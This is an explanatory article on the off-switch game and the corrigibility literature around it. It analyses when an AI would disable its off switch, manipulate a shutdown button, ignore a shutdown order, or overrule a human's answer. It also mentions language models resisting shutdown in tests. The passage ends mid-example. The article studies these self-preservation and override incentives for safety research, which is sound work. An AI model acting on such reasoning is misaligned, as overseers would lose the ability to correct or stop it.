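# The Off-Switch Game: Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell's 2017 argument that uncertainty about human preferences makes a machine accept shutdown

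## The shutdown problem and the game the authors set up

The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of a machine that can stop people from switching it off. Its two players are a human and a robot, which stands for any AI system. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, all at the University of California, Berkeley, built the model to find out when such a machine would have reason to leave its off switch alone. They posted *The Off-Switch Game* as a preprint in November 2016, presented it at a workshop of the AAAI conference in February 2017 and published it that August in the proceedings of IJCAI, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Their main result is that a robot unsure of what the human wants does better by leaving the switch working, provided the human decides well.

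The idea of using an off switch as a safeguard goes back at least to Alan Turing, who in a 1951 radio talk mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments to keep machines subservient. A machine has no survival instinct unless someone builds one in, which raises the question of why it would ever resist being switched off.

### Why a machine might resist

Steve Omohundro gave an influential answer in 2008, in a paper and a conference talk both called "The Basic AI Drives". The transcript of the talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), considers a robot built only to play chess. The robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so it gives a very low score to any action that lets someone turn it off, and it will work to prevent that. Survival here is an instrumental goal, one that the machine pursues because it serves some other goal. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016)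 remarked that very smart people kept disputing this logic, though a nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with it.

In June 2016, Russell wrote in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, published in Scientific American, that a robot whose sole instruction is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. He put this more briefly in *Provably Beneficial AI* (2017), writing "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

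Sceptics hold that a machine resists shutdown only if someone has programmed it to preserve itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a 2015 Tech Insider article on the opinions of Facebook's artificial intelligence expert for this view. It doesn't answer Omohundro, who never assumed a self-preservation instinct. His argument assumes first that the machine can represent its own off switch and has some way to reach it, and second that stopping the machine would make the outcome worse by the machine's own objective. Much software fails the first condition, and the sceptics are right about that software. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues challenged the second condition.

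### Making the machine indifferent

An earlier attempt had also worked on the objective. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the name corrigible to an AI system that cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Such a system tolerates shutdown, does not deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and keeps all of this true of any new system it builds. They then cut the subject down to what they called the shutdown problem. An agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The task is to write a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) under which the agent

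- shuts down if someone presses the button,
- does not try to prevent the press,
- does not try to bring the press about,
- builds only successors that also obey the button, and
- otherwise gets on with its ordinary job.

The obvious design scores outcomes by the ordinary utility function, U_N, until somebody presses the button, and then by a second function, U_S, which rewards stopping. Soares and colleagues proved that if the reward for stopping is too low, the agent will give up some utility to keep people away from the button. If the reward is too high, it will do the same to get the button pressed, for example by behaving so badly that the alarmed programmers press it.

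The repair they examined, which they took from work by their co-author Stuart Armstrong, is utility indifference. It adds a correction to the score in the pressed case. For a first action x the correction is

f(x) = E[U_N | not pressed, x] − E[U_S | pressed, x],

where E stands for the expected value, the average weighted by probability. With this term in place the agent expects exactly the same score whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will not pay anything, however little, to change the odds of a press. It does shut down on command.

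The agent also has two flaws. First, suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and a version that halts on the shutdown signal would take slightly longer to write. The agent skips that version, because the correction makes up for any score the agent would lose in a shutdown by omitting it. Second, the agent plans as if the button will stay unpressed. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected score is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, its expected score is 10, because the button now stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. So the agent builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't change how the coin lands.

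Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted the robot to have a reason to preserve its off switch, because an indifferent agent has no reason to disable the switch but also none to look after it. In *The Off Switch*, a set of slides for a talk on the project, Hadfield-Menell traces the problem to giving the robot a fixed reward and treating the human's decision as a chance event. The robot then does best to disable the switch if the reward ranks carrying on above shutdown, and to switch itself off if the reward ranks shutdown first. Leaving the decision to the human gives the robot a weighted average of the two outcomes, which can't be higher than the better one. Hadfield-Menell concludes that almost any reward function makes the robot in this problem "either useless or dangerous".

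Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues instead proposed making the robot uncertain about the objective and having it treat a press of the switch as evidence. Soares and colleagues had already considered uncertainty about utility and doubted that it would be enough. Their example, which they admit is overly simple, is an agent told to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans. It may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and may study people closely to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them. The agent is uncertain about what satisfies people but not about the goal of maximising satisfaction, which is where the programmers went wrong. The off-switch game avoids the example as stated, because its robot is unsure how good its action is for the human, all things considered, and the human's veto is direct evidence about that. But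 the robot still needs a built-in account of how human decisions relate to human interests, and if that account were wrong, the same objection would apply.

A third piece of work from the same period, Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), addresses a related but different problem, which is how to keep human interruptions from distorting what a robot learns. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time when it goes out, it rains, and a human has to shut it down and carry it in. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although the designers' reward function was correct from the start. Orseau and Armstrong proposed imposing the interruption directly on the robot's behaviour, so that it never counts as part of the task. They showed that some standard learning algorithms, such as Q-learning,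 already cope with this, while another, Sarsa, needs a modification. Their results assume a correct reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the two sets of results complementary, since their own concern whether a robot would let the human interrupt in the first place.

### A shared payoff that only the human knows

The game's general framework came from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which the same four authors wrote earlier in 2016. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function behind someone's behaviour by watching them act. They point out that a robot which adopted the reward function it inferred would watch a person's morning routine and end up wanting coffee itself, when it ought to want the person to have coffee. The technique also assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, whereas someone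 with a new robot would probably slow down, explain things and show it where the spare coffee is.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) deals with both points by modeling the situation as a two-player Markov game with identical payoffs. The game begins with a random draw of a starting state of the world and a parameter θ that determines what the human values. Both players know the probabilities behind the draw, but only the human sees θ. In each round, both players see the current state, choose actions, observe each other's choices and receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. This gives the robot a reason to learn and the human a reason to teach, even though neither is written into the objective. The CIRL paper also proves that there is an optimal pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

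Economists study a related situation in which an employer sets incentives for an employee who has their own desires. In CIRL the robot has no desires of its own, and any problem between the two players arises because the robot lacks information.

Russell presents the idea to general readers as three principles in the *Scientific American* article. The machine's only purpose is to realise human values, it starts out uncertain what those values are, and it learns about them from the choices people make.

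Researchers now use the broader term "assistance games". Hadfield-Menell told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that CIRL is a subclass of these games, that the off-switch game is an example, and that they are mainly a tool for analysis. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used the approach to build an agent. In *AssistanceZero*, they trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses they had in mind. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on a five-point scale, against 4.0 for an expert human helper. The researchers left applying the approach to language models for future work.

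### The rules of the game

The off-switch game is a single-round version of CIRL in which θ is one number, U_a, the amount the human gains or loses if the robot carries out a particular action a. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, for instance by disabling the switch. It can defer, written w(a), which means announcing the action and waiting with the switch still working. Or it can switch itself off, written s. If it defers, the human either stops it or lets it carry out the action. Both players receive the payoff shown.

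| Robot's move | Human would stop the action | Human would allow the action |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once (a) | U_a | U_a |
| Defer (w(a)) | 0 | U_a |
| Switch itself off (s) | 0 | 0 |

Shutdown can be given a value of 0 because only the difference in value between the action and shutdown matters. The human's decision affects the outcome only in the middle row.

For example, a robot might be about to book a hotel room for someone who has never managed to spell out how they weigh price against quiet or a short walk to the station. Compared with no booking, the room could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to this person, and the robot considers every value in that range equally likely. This probability distribution is the robot's prior, meaning its belief before any evidence comes in. Booking at once is worth +10 in expectation, the average of that range, and switching off is worth 0.

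The value of deferring depends on how the human decides. Write π(U_a) for the probability that the human allows an action worth U_a. The incentive to defer is then

Δ = E[π(U_a) · U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0},

the expected value of deferring minus that of the robot's best alternative. (The paper's prose describes Δ as the difference between a and the next best option, but its equation has w(a) in that place.) When Δ is positive the robot defers, and when it is negative the robot either acts or switches itself off, whichever has the higher expected value. Subtracting each alternative separately gives an equivalent form:

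Δ = min{E[−U_a · (1 − π(U_a))], E[U_a · π(U_a)]}.

The first term is the gain over acting at once, which equals the losses the human's vetoes prevent minus any benefits they block. The second is the gain over switching off, which comes from the actions the human allows.

Suppose the person in the hotel case decides by tossing a coin. Then π is ½ whatever the room is worth, deferring has an expected value of half of +10, and Δ = 5 − 10 = −5, so the robot books the room without asking. This is a numerical example of the chance-event problem. Avoiding it requires a human whose decisions correlate with the value of U_a.

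### What the model takes for granted

Some of the game's assumptions are explicit in the paper and others sit in the payoff table. Six of them matter for the argument.

1. Human and robot share one payoff. The robot gets nothing from staying on as such, and nothing from the action except what the human gets.

2. The robot is unsure of U_a. Its belief also matches the distribution from which U_a is really drawn, so it is uncertain to the right degree.

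3. The human knows U_a and acts on it. In the base case the human is rational in a narrow sense, allowing the action exactly when U_a is not negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not suppose that people can write their utility function down, only that their choices follow it, at least probabilistically.

4. Asking is free. The human's time costs nothing and the action loses no value through delay. Disabling the switch is free as well, and the authors mention a charge for that as one possible extension.

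5. There is one round, and the human's decision is the only thing from which the robot can learn about U_a. The authors name this as an important limitation. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult the source and then make up its own mind.

6. The robot maximises expected utility. It ranks its three moves by their probability-weighted average payoff, with no extra caution about the worst case.

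## Why an uncertain robot defers to a rational human

Given these assumptions, the main result takes only a few lines of algebra. If the robot defers to a rational human, the payoff is U_a when the action is good and 0 when it is bad. To compare this with the robot's other two moves, it helps to split the robot's belief into a good part and a bad part. Let

G = E[U_a | U_a > 0] · Pr(U_a > 0)

be the expected gain from good actions, which is the chance that the action is good times its average value when it is. Let

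L = E[−U_a | U_a < 0] · Pr(U_a < 0)

be the expected loss from bad ones, expressed as a positive number. The three moves then have these values:

- Acting at once is worth G − L, because the robot takes the bad outcomes along with the good.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth G, because the human blocks every loss and lets every gain through.

So deferring beats acting by L and beats switching off by G. Since Δ compares deferring with the better of the two alternatives,

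Δ = min{L, G}.

Neither quantity can be negative, so Δ can't be either. This is the first half of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' Theorem 1, that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives. The second half is that deferring is the robot's single best move if it gives some probability to U_a being positive and some to its being negative, because G and L are then both above zero, and so is Δ.

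This robot loses nothing by allowing a veto, because a rational human vetoes only actions the robot would have rejected if it had known U_a. The proof holds however confident the robot is that its action is good, as long as it isn't completely sure.

### The hotel in numbers

The hotel example comes from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. With the original range of −40 to +60, the room has a 60% chance of being welcome, with an average value of 30 if it is, so G = 18. It has a 40% chance of being unwelcome, with an average loss of 20 if it is, so L = 8. Booking at once is worth 10 and deferring is worth 18, so Δ = 8.

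In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, a philosophical critique of the game, Neth (2025) considers a more confident robot, whose range runs from −10 to +90. This robot is 90% sure that the person will like the room. Booking at once is worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Δ falls to 0.5. The table compares these two cases with three others.

| Robot's belief about the room | Best alternative to deferring | Value of deferring | Δ |
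|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 (book) | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to +90 | 40 (book) | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| −90 to +110 | 10 (book) | 30.25 | 20.25 |
| −60 to +40 | 0 (switch off) | 8 | 8 |
| +5 to +95 | 50 (book) | 50 | 0 |

The first and third rows have the same average, but the wider range more than doubles the incentive to defer, Δ. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot a bell-shaped belief, Δ also rose as the belief spread out, and it fell as the average moved away from zero in either direction.

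In the fourth row, the robot expects the room to be a bad choice on average, so on its own it would switch itself off. With a rational human available, it proposes the room anyway, because there is a 40% chance that the person wants it and a refusal leaves things no worse than if the robot had switched itself off. The theorem therefore applies to a robot that would otherwise fail to help as well as to one that would otherwise do harm.

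The last row shows that uncertainty doesn't always give a robot a reason to defer. This robot is very unsure how much the person will like the room, but it is sure that they will like it to some degree. The person's answer therefore can't change what happens, and Δ is 0. To gain from deferring, the robot must be unsure whether the action is good or bad.

### Why uncertainty alone is not enough

Suppose lightning trips the switch instead of a person, and stops the booking one time in ten, whatever the room is worth. In the first hotel case, announcing the booking and waiting is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, against 10 for booking at once, so Δ = −1. Widening the range to −90 to +110 leaves Δ at −1, although the same change raised it from 8 to 20.25 when a rational human held the switch.

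Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a human's decision to switch the robot off with a lightning strike that does the same. Lightning is a chance event, like the coin toss, so waiting for it can never beat the robot's best alternative. The robot therefore has a reason to disable a switch that lightning could trigger, just as a householder has a reason to put up a lightning rod.

Most AI research ignores uncertainty about rewards, and the lightning case helps to explain why it usually can. The standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process, in which an agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. Suppose the agent doesn't know which of several reward functions is right, and nothing it will ever observe bears on the question. Its plan then can't depend on which function is right. A plan's expected total reward is a probability-weighted sum, so averaging the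 reward functions before adding up the rewards gives the same total. The agent can therefore replace its uncertainty with the average reward function and behave exactly as before.

In the hotel case with lightning, a robot that is sure the room is worth 10 and a robot that thinks it is worth anything from −40 to +60 both book at once. With a rational human, the two robots differ, because the plan "book if the person agrees" leads to different actions at different values of U_a, and its worth of 18 to the uncertain robot depends on the whole range. Giving a machine a probability distribution over objectives therefore does not by itself make it any more willing to be switched off. The machine must also treat the human's decision as evidence about which objective is right.

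### A robot that is certain

Corollary 1 in the paper covers a robot whose belief puts all its probability on one value of U_a. If that value is positive, the best alternative to deferring is to act, and deferring loses U_a whenever the human wrongly stops the action. If the value is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, and deferring does harm whenever the human wrongly allows the action. So

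Δ = −U_a · (1 − π(U_a)) when U_a ≥ 0, and

Δ = U_a · π(U_a) when U_a < 0.

Neither expression can be greater than zero. (In the published paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attach each expression to the opposite sign of U_a. With the cases that way round, Δ could never be negative, however badly the human decided, which contradicts the corollary. The corollary itself is correct.)

A robot that is certain how much the human values an action is therefore at best indifferent between deferring and acting, and only if it expects the human to make the right decision. Suppose it is sure the room is worth 10 and thinks there is a one in a hundred chance that the person will refuse by mistake. Then Δ = −0.1, and the robot books without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the robot already knows what it is supposed to do. The human's veto can't improve its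 choice and may make it worse.

Even the favourable case is weak, because it only brings back the indifference of Soares and colleagues' agent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot could know a person's preferences exactly and still lack some fact that the person has. The person may know that workmen are about to dig up the street outside the hotel. A robot that allows for such facts is still uncertain about U_a, so it still has a reason to ask.

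### Deferring as a way of learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their argument to a theorem in decision theory, according to which free information never has a negative expected value. The best-known proof is I. J. Good's, from 1967. In Good's setting an agent has to choose among several actions and may first observe, at no cost, some piece of evidence e. Write d for any of the available actions. Choosing now is worth max E[d], the expected value of the action that currently looks best. Observing first is worth

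Σ Pr(e) · max E[d | e],

which takes the best action in the light of each possible piece of evidence and averages over the evidence. Good proved that this sum is never smaller than max E[d]. Whatever the agent observes, the action that looked best beforehand is still available. The best action after the observation must be at least as good as that one, given what the agent now believes, and it will be better if the evidence gives the agent a reason to change its mind.

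In the first hotel case, the evidence is the person's yes or no. Booking is worth 30 after a yes and −20 after a no, so the robot should book only after a yes. Observing the answer first is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, which is 8 more than choosing now. With a rational human, Δ is the value of information, which is the most the robot would give up to hear the answer.

The comparison is imperfect because Good's agent receives the evidence and then chooses for itself, whereas a robot that defers lets the human choose. If the human is rational, the resulting action is the same, but Neth shows that it can differ when the human's signals are misleading. The comparison is still useful because decision theorists know a good deal about when Good's theorem fails, and the off-switch game shares several of its weaknesses.

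### When asking has a price

Good's theorem applies only when evidence can be gathered without loss, and the game likewise assumes that asking loses nothing. If the interruption of being asked lowers the person's utility by c, the robot asks only when c is less than Δ. In the hotel cases, Δ is 8 for the unsure robot and 0.5 for the confident one. If c is 1, the unsure robot asks, while the confident one books immediately, despite a one-in-ten chance that the person doesn't want the room.

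For small decisions, people probably want a robot to act without asking. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile*, imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a couch cushion. It would never do anything unwelcome, but it would be practically useless. If a robot asks at every step, the number of questions grows in proportion to the length of the task, so the best robot will sometimes take an uncertain action without asking. By the off-switch game's standard, it has bypassed the human. Yet it still values the human's feedback and stops when told to, so Freedman and Gleave doubt that this standard identifies the behaviour people should care about.

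The stakes matter as much as the robot's confidence. If every value in the confident hotel case were a thousand times larger, Δ would be 500 instead of 0.5, while the burden of asking a question would stay about the same. That burden therefore mostly discourages questions about small matters, provided the robot's belief gives large losses their proper weight. A robot that wrongly rules out serious harm will skip important questions too.

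Neth mentions that asking may have another drawback, because a proposal might change what the person wants. Good's theorem assumes that gathering evidence leaves the agent's options and utilities unchanged. If a proposal can change preferences, a robot that scores well when people are satisfied could have a reason to nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, and a working off switch would not prevent this.

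### When the game goes on

Freedman and Gleave also let the game run for many rounds. In their version nobody can force the robot off, so it has to choose whether to obey. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two actions, a, which is worth −1, and b, which is worth +1. The robot doesn't know either value. It proposes a in the first round, and the human tells it to shut down.

The robot correctly concludes that a is not worth doing. But 99 rounds remain, and if it shut down it would lose the chance to learn about b. It therefore does nothing for the rest of the round and proposes b in the next one. The robot ignores an order to shut down even though it shares the human's payoff and assumes the human is perfectly rational.

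In a single round, stopping the action and shutting down the robot are equivalent, since both are worth 0. Over many rounds they differ, and the robot can't tell from a yes or no which one the human means.

Freedman and Gleave repair the game by giving the human a third reply, "wait", which blocks the action but leaves the robot running. A rational human who knew that b was worthwhile would say "wait", so a robot that hears "shut down" can infer that it has nothing worthwhile left to propose and therefore no reason to stay on. This repair is demanding for the human, who must now judge everything the robot might do in the remaining rounds.

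Even without the repair, the disobedient robot doesn't take the action the human refused. Freedman and Gleave think this sort of behaviour may be enough to avert the worst outcomes, and they suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. That seems fair for this example, where the robot at worst waits and asks again. The same behaviour would be less reassuring if the human wanted the robot off because of something the robot couldn't see.

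### Robots that follow other rules

The game also assumes that the robot maximises expected utility. Neth's first objection is that a robot built differently might turn down free information, and so have no incentive to consult the human. It might, for example, use risk-weighted expected utility, a theory defended by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which allows an agent to give extra weight to the worst possible outcomes. Evidence is sometimes misleading, and such an agent may give the risk of being misled so much weight that it prefers not to get the evidence.

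A similar problem affects agents with imprecise beliefs, meaning agents that use a range of probabilities when they lack the information to settle on one. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to these agents under the plausible existing theories of how they should decide.

Theorem 1 still holds if the robot is risk-averse or has imprecise beliefs. With a rational human, deferring yields the larger of U_a and 0, so it does at least as well as acting or switching off at every possible value of U_a, not merely on average. An agent can treat risk or ambiguity in almost any way and still rank deferring at least as high as the other two options. A robot that looked only at the worst case would score booking the first hotel at −40 and deferring at 0. It might switch itself off, since that also scores 0, but it would not book without asking. Neth's point about risk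 and ambiguity starts to matter when the human's answer can be wrong.

Good's theorem requires the agent to be certain that it will revise its beliefs by conditionalization, the standard rule for taking evidence into account. Neth argues that a real machine shouldn't be certain of this. Exact conditionalization is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. A sufficiently advanced machine would also realise that it is a physical object whose updating could go wrong.

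Suppose the confident hotel robot makes the final decision itself after hearing the person's answer, and believes it might update incorrectly and leave the room unbooked whatever the person said. Without this risk, asking was worth 40.5 and booking at once was worth 40, so the robot does better not to ask if the chance of such an error is more than 1 in 81. The problem does not arise if the human's decision takes effect without going through the robot's reasoning, as with an ordinary power switch. Neth accepts that the objection depends on which of these arrangements the game describes.

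A referee for Neth's paper replied that if machines with unusual attitudes to risk and ambiguity are dangerous, people could simply not build them. Neth calls this reasonable but sees not building them as a significant drawback, because many people are themselves sensitive to risk and ambiguity and might want the machines that act for them to be sensitive in the same way. The reply is strong where designers can choose the decision rule, but it doesn't help with faulty updating, which nobody chooses.

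Neth assumes for the sake of argument that present AI systems maximise expected utility, but leaves open whether they do. Nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. Language models have resisted shutdown in some tests, but Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) found that in one of these the resistance vanished once the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority over the task.

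## What happens when the human errs or knows less than the robot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show a big red off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool. The car's task, driving safely to the school, is already clear. If something were wrong with its driving, the toddler would hardly understand the problem, let alone respond sensibly. This argument depends on the toddler's limited reasoning, so it doesn't apply to an adult passenger with a physical disability.

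Theorem 1 assumes a rational human, so it doesn't cover the car example. Whether a robot should defer to someone who makes mistakes depends on how often they make them, which mistakes they make, and how unsure the robot is at the start about what the person wants.

### Random mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study one simple kind of fallible person, the noisily rational human, who errs at random but less often when more is at stake. This person allows an action worth U_a with probability

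π(U_a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U_a/β)).

The parameter β sets how error-prone the person is. As β approaches 0, they become perfectly rational, and as it grows, their decisions approach a coin toss. With β = 10, they make the wrong decision 27% of the time when the action is worth 10 or −10, but less than 1% of the time when it is worth 50 or −50.

Theorem 2 gives the incentive to defer when the robot's belief about U_a is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

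Δ = σ² · E[π′(U_a)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′ is the slope of π, so E[π′(U_a)] measures how strongly the human's choice responds, on average, to the value of the action. C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess, either by stopping an action the robot would have taken or by allowing one it would have ruled out.

The proof uses the standard fact that if X is normal and f is a smooth function, then E[X · f(X)] = μ · E[f(X)] + σ² · E[f′(X)]. Substituting U_a for X and π for f gives the value of deferring, μ · E[π] + σ² · E[π′]. When μ is positive, the robot's best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ from the value of deferring leaves σ² · E[π′] − μ · (1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability that the human stops the action. When μ is negative, the best alternative is worth 0, and E[π] is the probability that the human allows an action the robot would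 have ruled out.

The term |μ| · Pr(C) is the expected utility the robot would lose from overrides if they were unrelated to U_a, like the lightning strikes. The other term is the benefit of the overrides' responding to U_a. If μ is 0, the first term is 0, so the robot defers to any noisily rational human who does even slightly better than chance. If a person were on average less likely to allow an action the better it was, Δ would be negative whatever the robot believed.

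The next table gives Δ for a robot that expects its action to be worth 10.

| Human | Unsure robot (σ = 20) | Confident robot (σ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 3.96 | 0.04 |
| Noisily rational, β = 10 | 2.10 | −2.31 |
| Chooses at random | −5 | −5 |

In the middle row, both robots deal with the same person, but the unsure one asks and the confident one goes ahead. The bottom row gives the same result as the earlier coin toss, however unsure the robot is. The toddler's car belongs near the bottom of the right-hand column.

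### Any belief and other mistakes

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) dropped the assumptions that people always err in this pattern and that the robot's belief is a bell curve. They had in mind people whose preferences are inconsistent, and people who can't process information fast enough, as in stock trades that take milliseconds.

Game theory normally deals with rational players, so "The Off-Switch Game" represents an erring human as a rational one who sometimes has the opposite utility function. This works because the human has only two possible replies, so someone who picks the wrong one makes the same choice as a person seeking the worst outcome. The robot doesn't know which type of human it faces, just as it doesn't know U_a.

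Five statistics then settle the robot's choice: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each of those two cases. The first three determine G, the expected gain from good actions, and L, the expected loss from bad ones, both familiar from Theorem 1. Write r₊ for the chance that the human allows a good action and r₋ for the chance that they block a bad one. Deferring is worth

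r₊ · G − (1 − r₋) · L,

which is the gain from the good actions the human lets through minus the loss from the bad ones. Acting at once is worth G − L. Subtracting, deferring beats acting by

r₋ · L − (1 − r₊) · G.

So the robot should act without asking when the expected loss from good actions wrongly blocked exceeds the expected saving from bad actions rightly blocked. (This assumes that acting beats switching off. If it doesn't, the robot should compare the value of deferring with 0.)

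Wängberg and colleagues overstate their result when they present the five statistics as sufficient for any pattern of error. Suppose good actions are equally likely to be worth 10 or 90, and the human wrongly blocks half of them. The formula gives a loss of 25 per good action, half the average value of 50. But if the human blocks only the actions worth 10, the loss is 5, and if they block only those worth 90, it is 45. The five statistics are enough when the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the action is good or bad. A noisily rational human makes most of their mistakes when little is at stake, so the formula overstates the damage. The rule in words still holds because it compares the expected losses themselves.

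Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, raise two other objections. The first is that it is counterintuitive to model a person who makes mistakes as someone who minimises their own utility. This objection is mostly about interpretation, because with two options the algebra is the same whatever the reason for the mistake. It would matter more with three options, where a confused person might well pick the middle one. The second objection, which identifies a real omission, is that the robot in this model never learns the human's preferences from the human's behaviour, although that was one of Russell's three principles.

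In Benavoli and colleagues' version of the game, the human first sends the robot a message containing choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates the human's tastes from these choices, then decides whether to try a new recipe, keep the old one or defer. This version reproduces the original results for a rational human and for a robot with no uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 cases in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's tastes never deferred, whereas robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. If sending messages burdens the human, the robot without uncertainty does not defer even to a rational human. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid models that give no measure of uncertainty, such as many ordinary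 neural networks. By their theorem, a robot defers to a fallible human only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty does not guarantee that it will defer.

### The hotel when the answer may be wrong

Neth's second objection to the off-switch game is that a robot may not be certain of learning what the human really wants. The robot might mishear a yes as a no, or the person might be lying, perhaps for strategic reasons, or deceiving themselves.

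Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon describe another source of apparent error in a follow-up, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). Companies often train language models on people's choices between two answers, and people have to pick one even if they find the two impossible to compare. They may then choose differently on different days. A robot that assumes one option in every pair is better would see them as prone to error, although they have made no mistake about their own preferences.

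Suppose the person in the hotel case gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether or not they would like the room. Then r₊ and r₋ are both 1 − ε, and asking beats booking at once only if

ε < L / (G + L).

For the confident robot, whose range is −10 to +90, L is 0.5 and G is 40.5, so the limit is 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. For the unsure robot, whose range is −40 to +60, L is 8 and G is 18, so the limit is 8/26, or about 31%. At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth 39.68 to the confident robot and booking is worth 40. For the unsure robot, deferring is worth 17.48 and booking is worth 10.

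An error rate above 1% may seem pessimistic for a simple question about a hotel. Neth replies that a more confident robot would have a lower limit, so for any error rate above zero, some robot would be confident enough to refuse to defer. If the range ran from −1 to +99, for example, the limit would be about one in 10,000.

Higher stakes make the burden of asking matter less, but by themselves they don't reduce the problem of wrong answers, because they multiply G and L equally and leave the limit on ε unchanged. They do help if people take more care over important decisions, as the noisily rational human does. That is plausible for slips of attention, but less so for self-deception. Neth borrows a high-stakes case from Russell, in which a robot has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot is confident enough in the plan and doubtful enough about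 people's answers, it carries out the plan without asking.

One possible fix is to build the robot to assume people's answers are always accurate. Neth doubts this would work, because many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, require a realistic picture of human psychology. A machine that couldn't allow for misleading signals would do badly at these tasks, and people would be unlikely to use it for important work.

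### Listening without obeying

The confident robot in this example meets all the conditions of Good's theorem, so hearing the person's answer never leaves it worse off in expectation. It still does better not to defer because, as Neth points out, deferring also means giving up the option of overruling the answer.

Suppose the person errs 2% of the time, and the robot hears a no but can still choose for itself. It then puts the chance that the person really doesn't want the room at about 84%. It books anyway, because booking an unwelcome room loses 5 on average, while failing to book a welcome one gives up 45. It would also book after a yes, so the expected value is 40 whether or not it hears the answer first. In this example, as the error rate rises, the robot stops deferring at the same point where it would start overruling a refusal. The robot still has a reason to listen in general, but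 Neth finds this "cold comfort" if it may then ignore what it hears.

A referee for Neth's paper objected that a robot shouldn't always defer to people who may be wrong, as in the example of the toddler's car. Milli and colleagues had also defended this view in 2017. Neth accepts that the robot is acting rationally given its beliefs, and that its behaviour looks fine to an outside observer if its prior is reasonable. But with a strange prior, the same reasoning can lead to terrible decisions. The off-switch game was appealing because designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly, since the robot would defer whenever it had them wrong. If the human can err, designers have to get the prior right instead, which Neth thinks is probably just as hard.

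The two hotel robots show this. If the person errs 5% of the time, the unsure robot asks and the confident one doesn't, though they differ only in their priors. The referee's point justifies building robots that sometimes decline to defer, but it doesn't give designers a way to ensure that the robots decline in the right cases.

### A rational human with less information

So far the human has known how good the action is, even if the human's answer didn't always reflect it. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) consider a perfectly rational human and a robot who each see only part of the situation, and not necessarily the same part. They point out that shutdown matters most with very capable machines, which may well know things that people don't.

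In their File Deletion Game, a person wants a robot's help deleting some files. The person's computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The robot gets code from another AI agent. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the robot knows which it has. Not running the code is worth 0, and the payoffs for running it are as follows:

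| Person's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code fails harmlessly on the newer one. If the robot always asks, a person with version 1.0 expects the code to be worth −1, the average of +3 and −5, and refuses. A person with version 2.0 expects +2 and agrees. Since the two versions are equally likely, always asking yields an average of 1.

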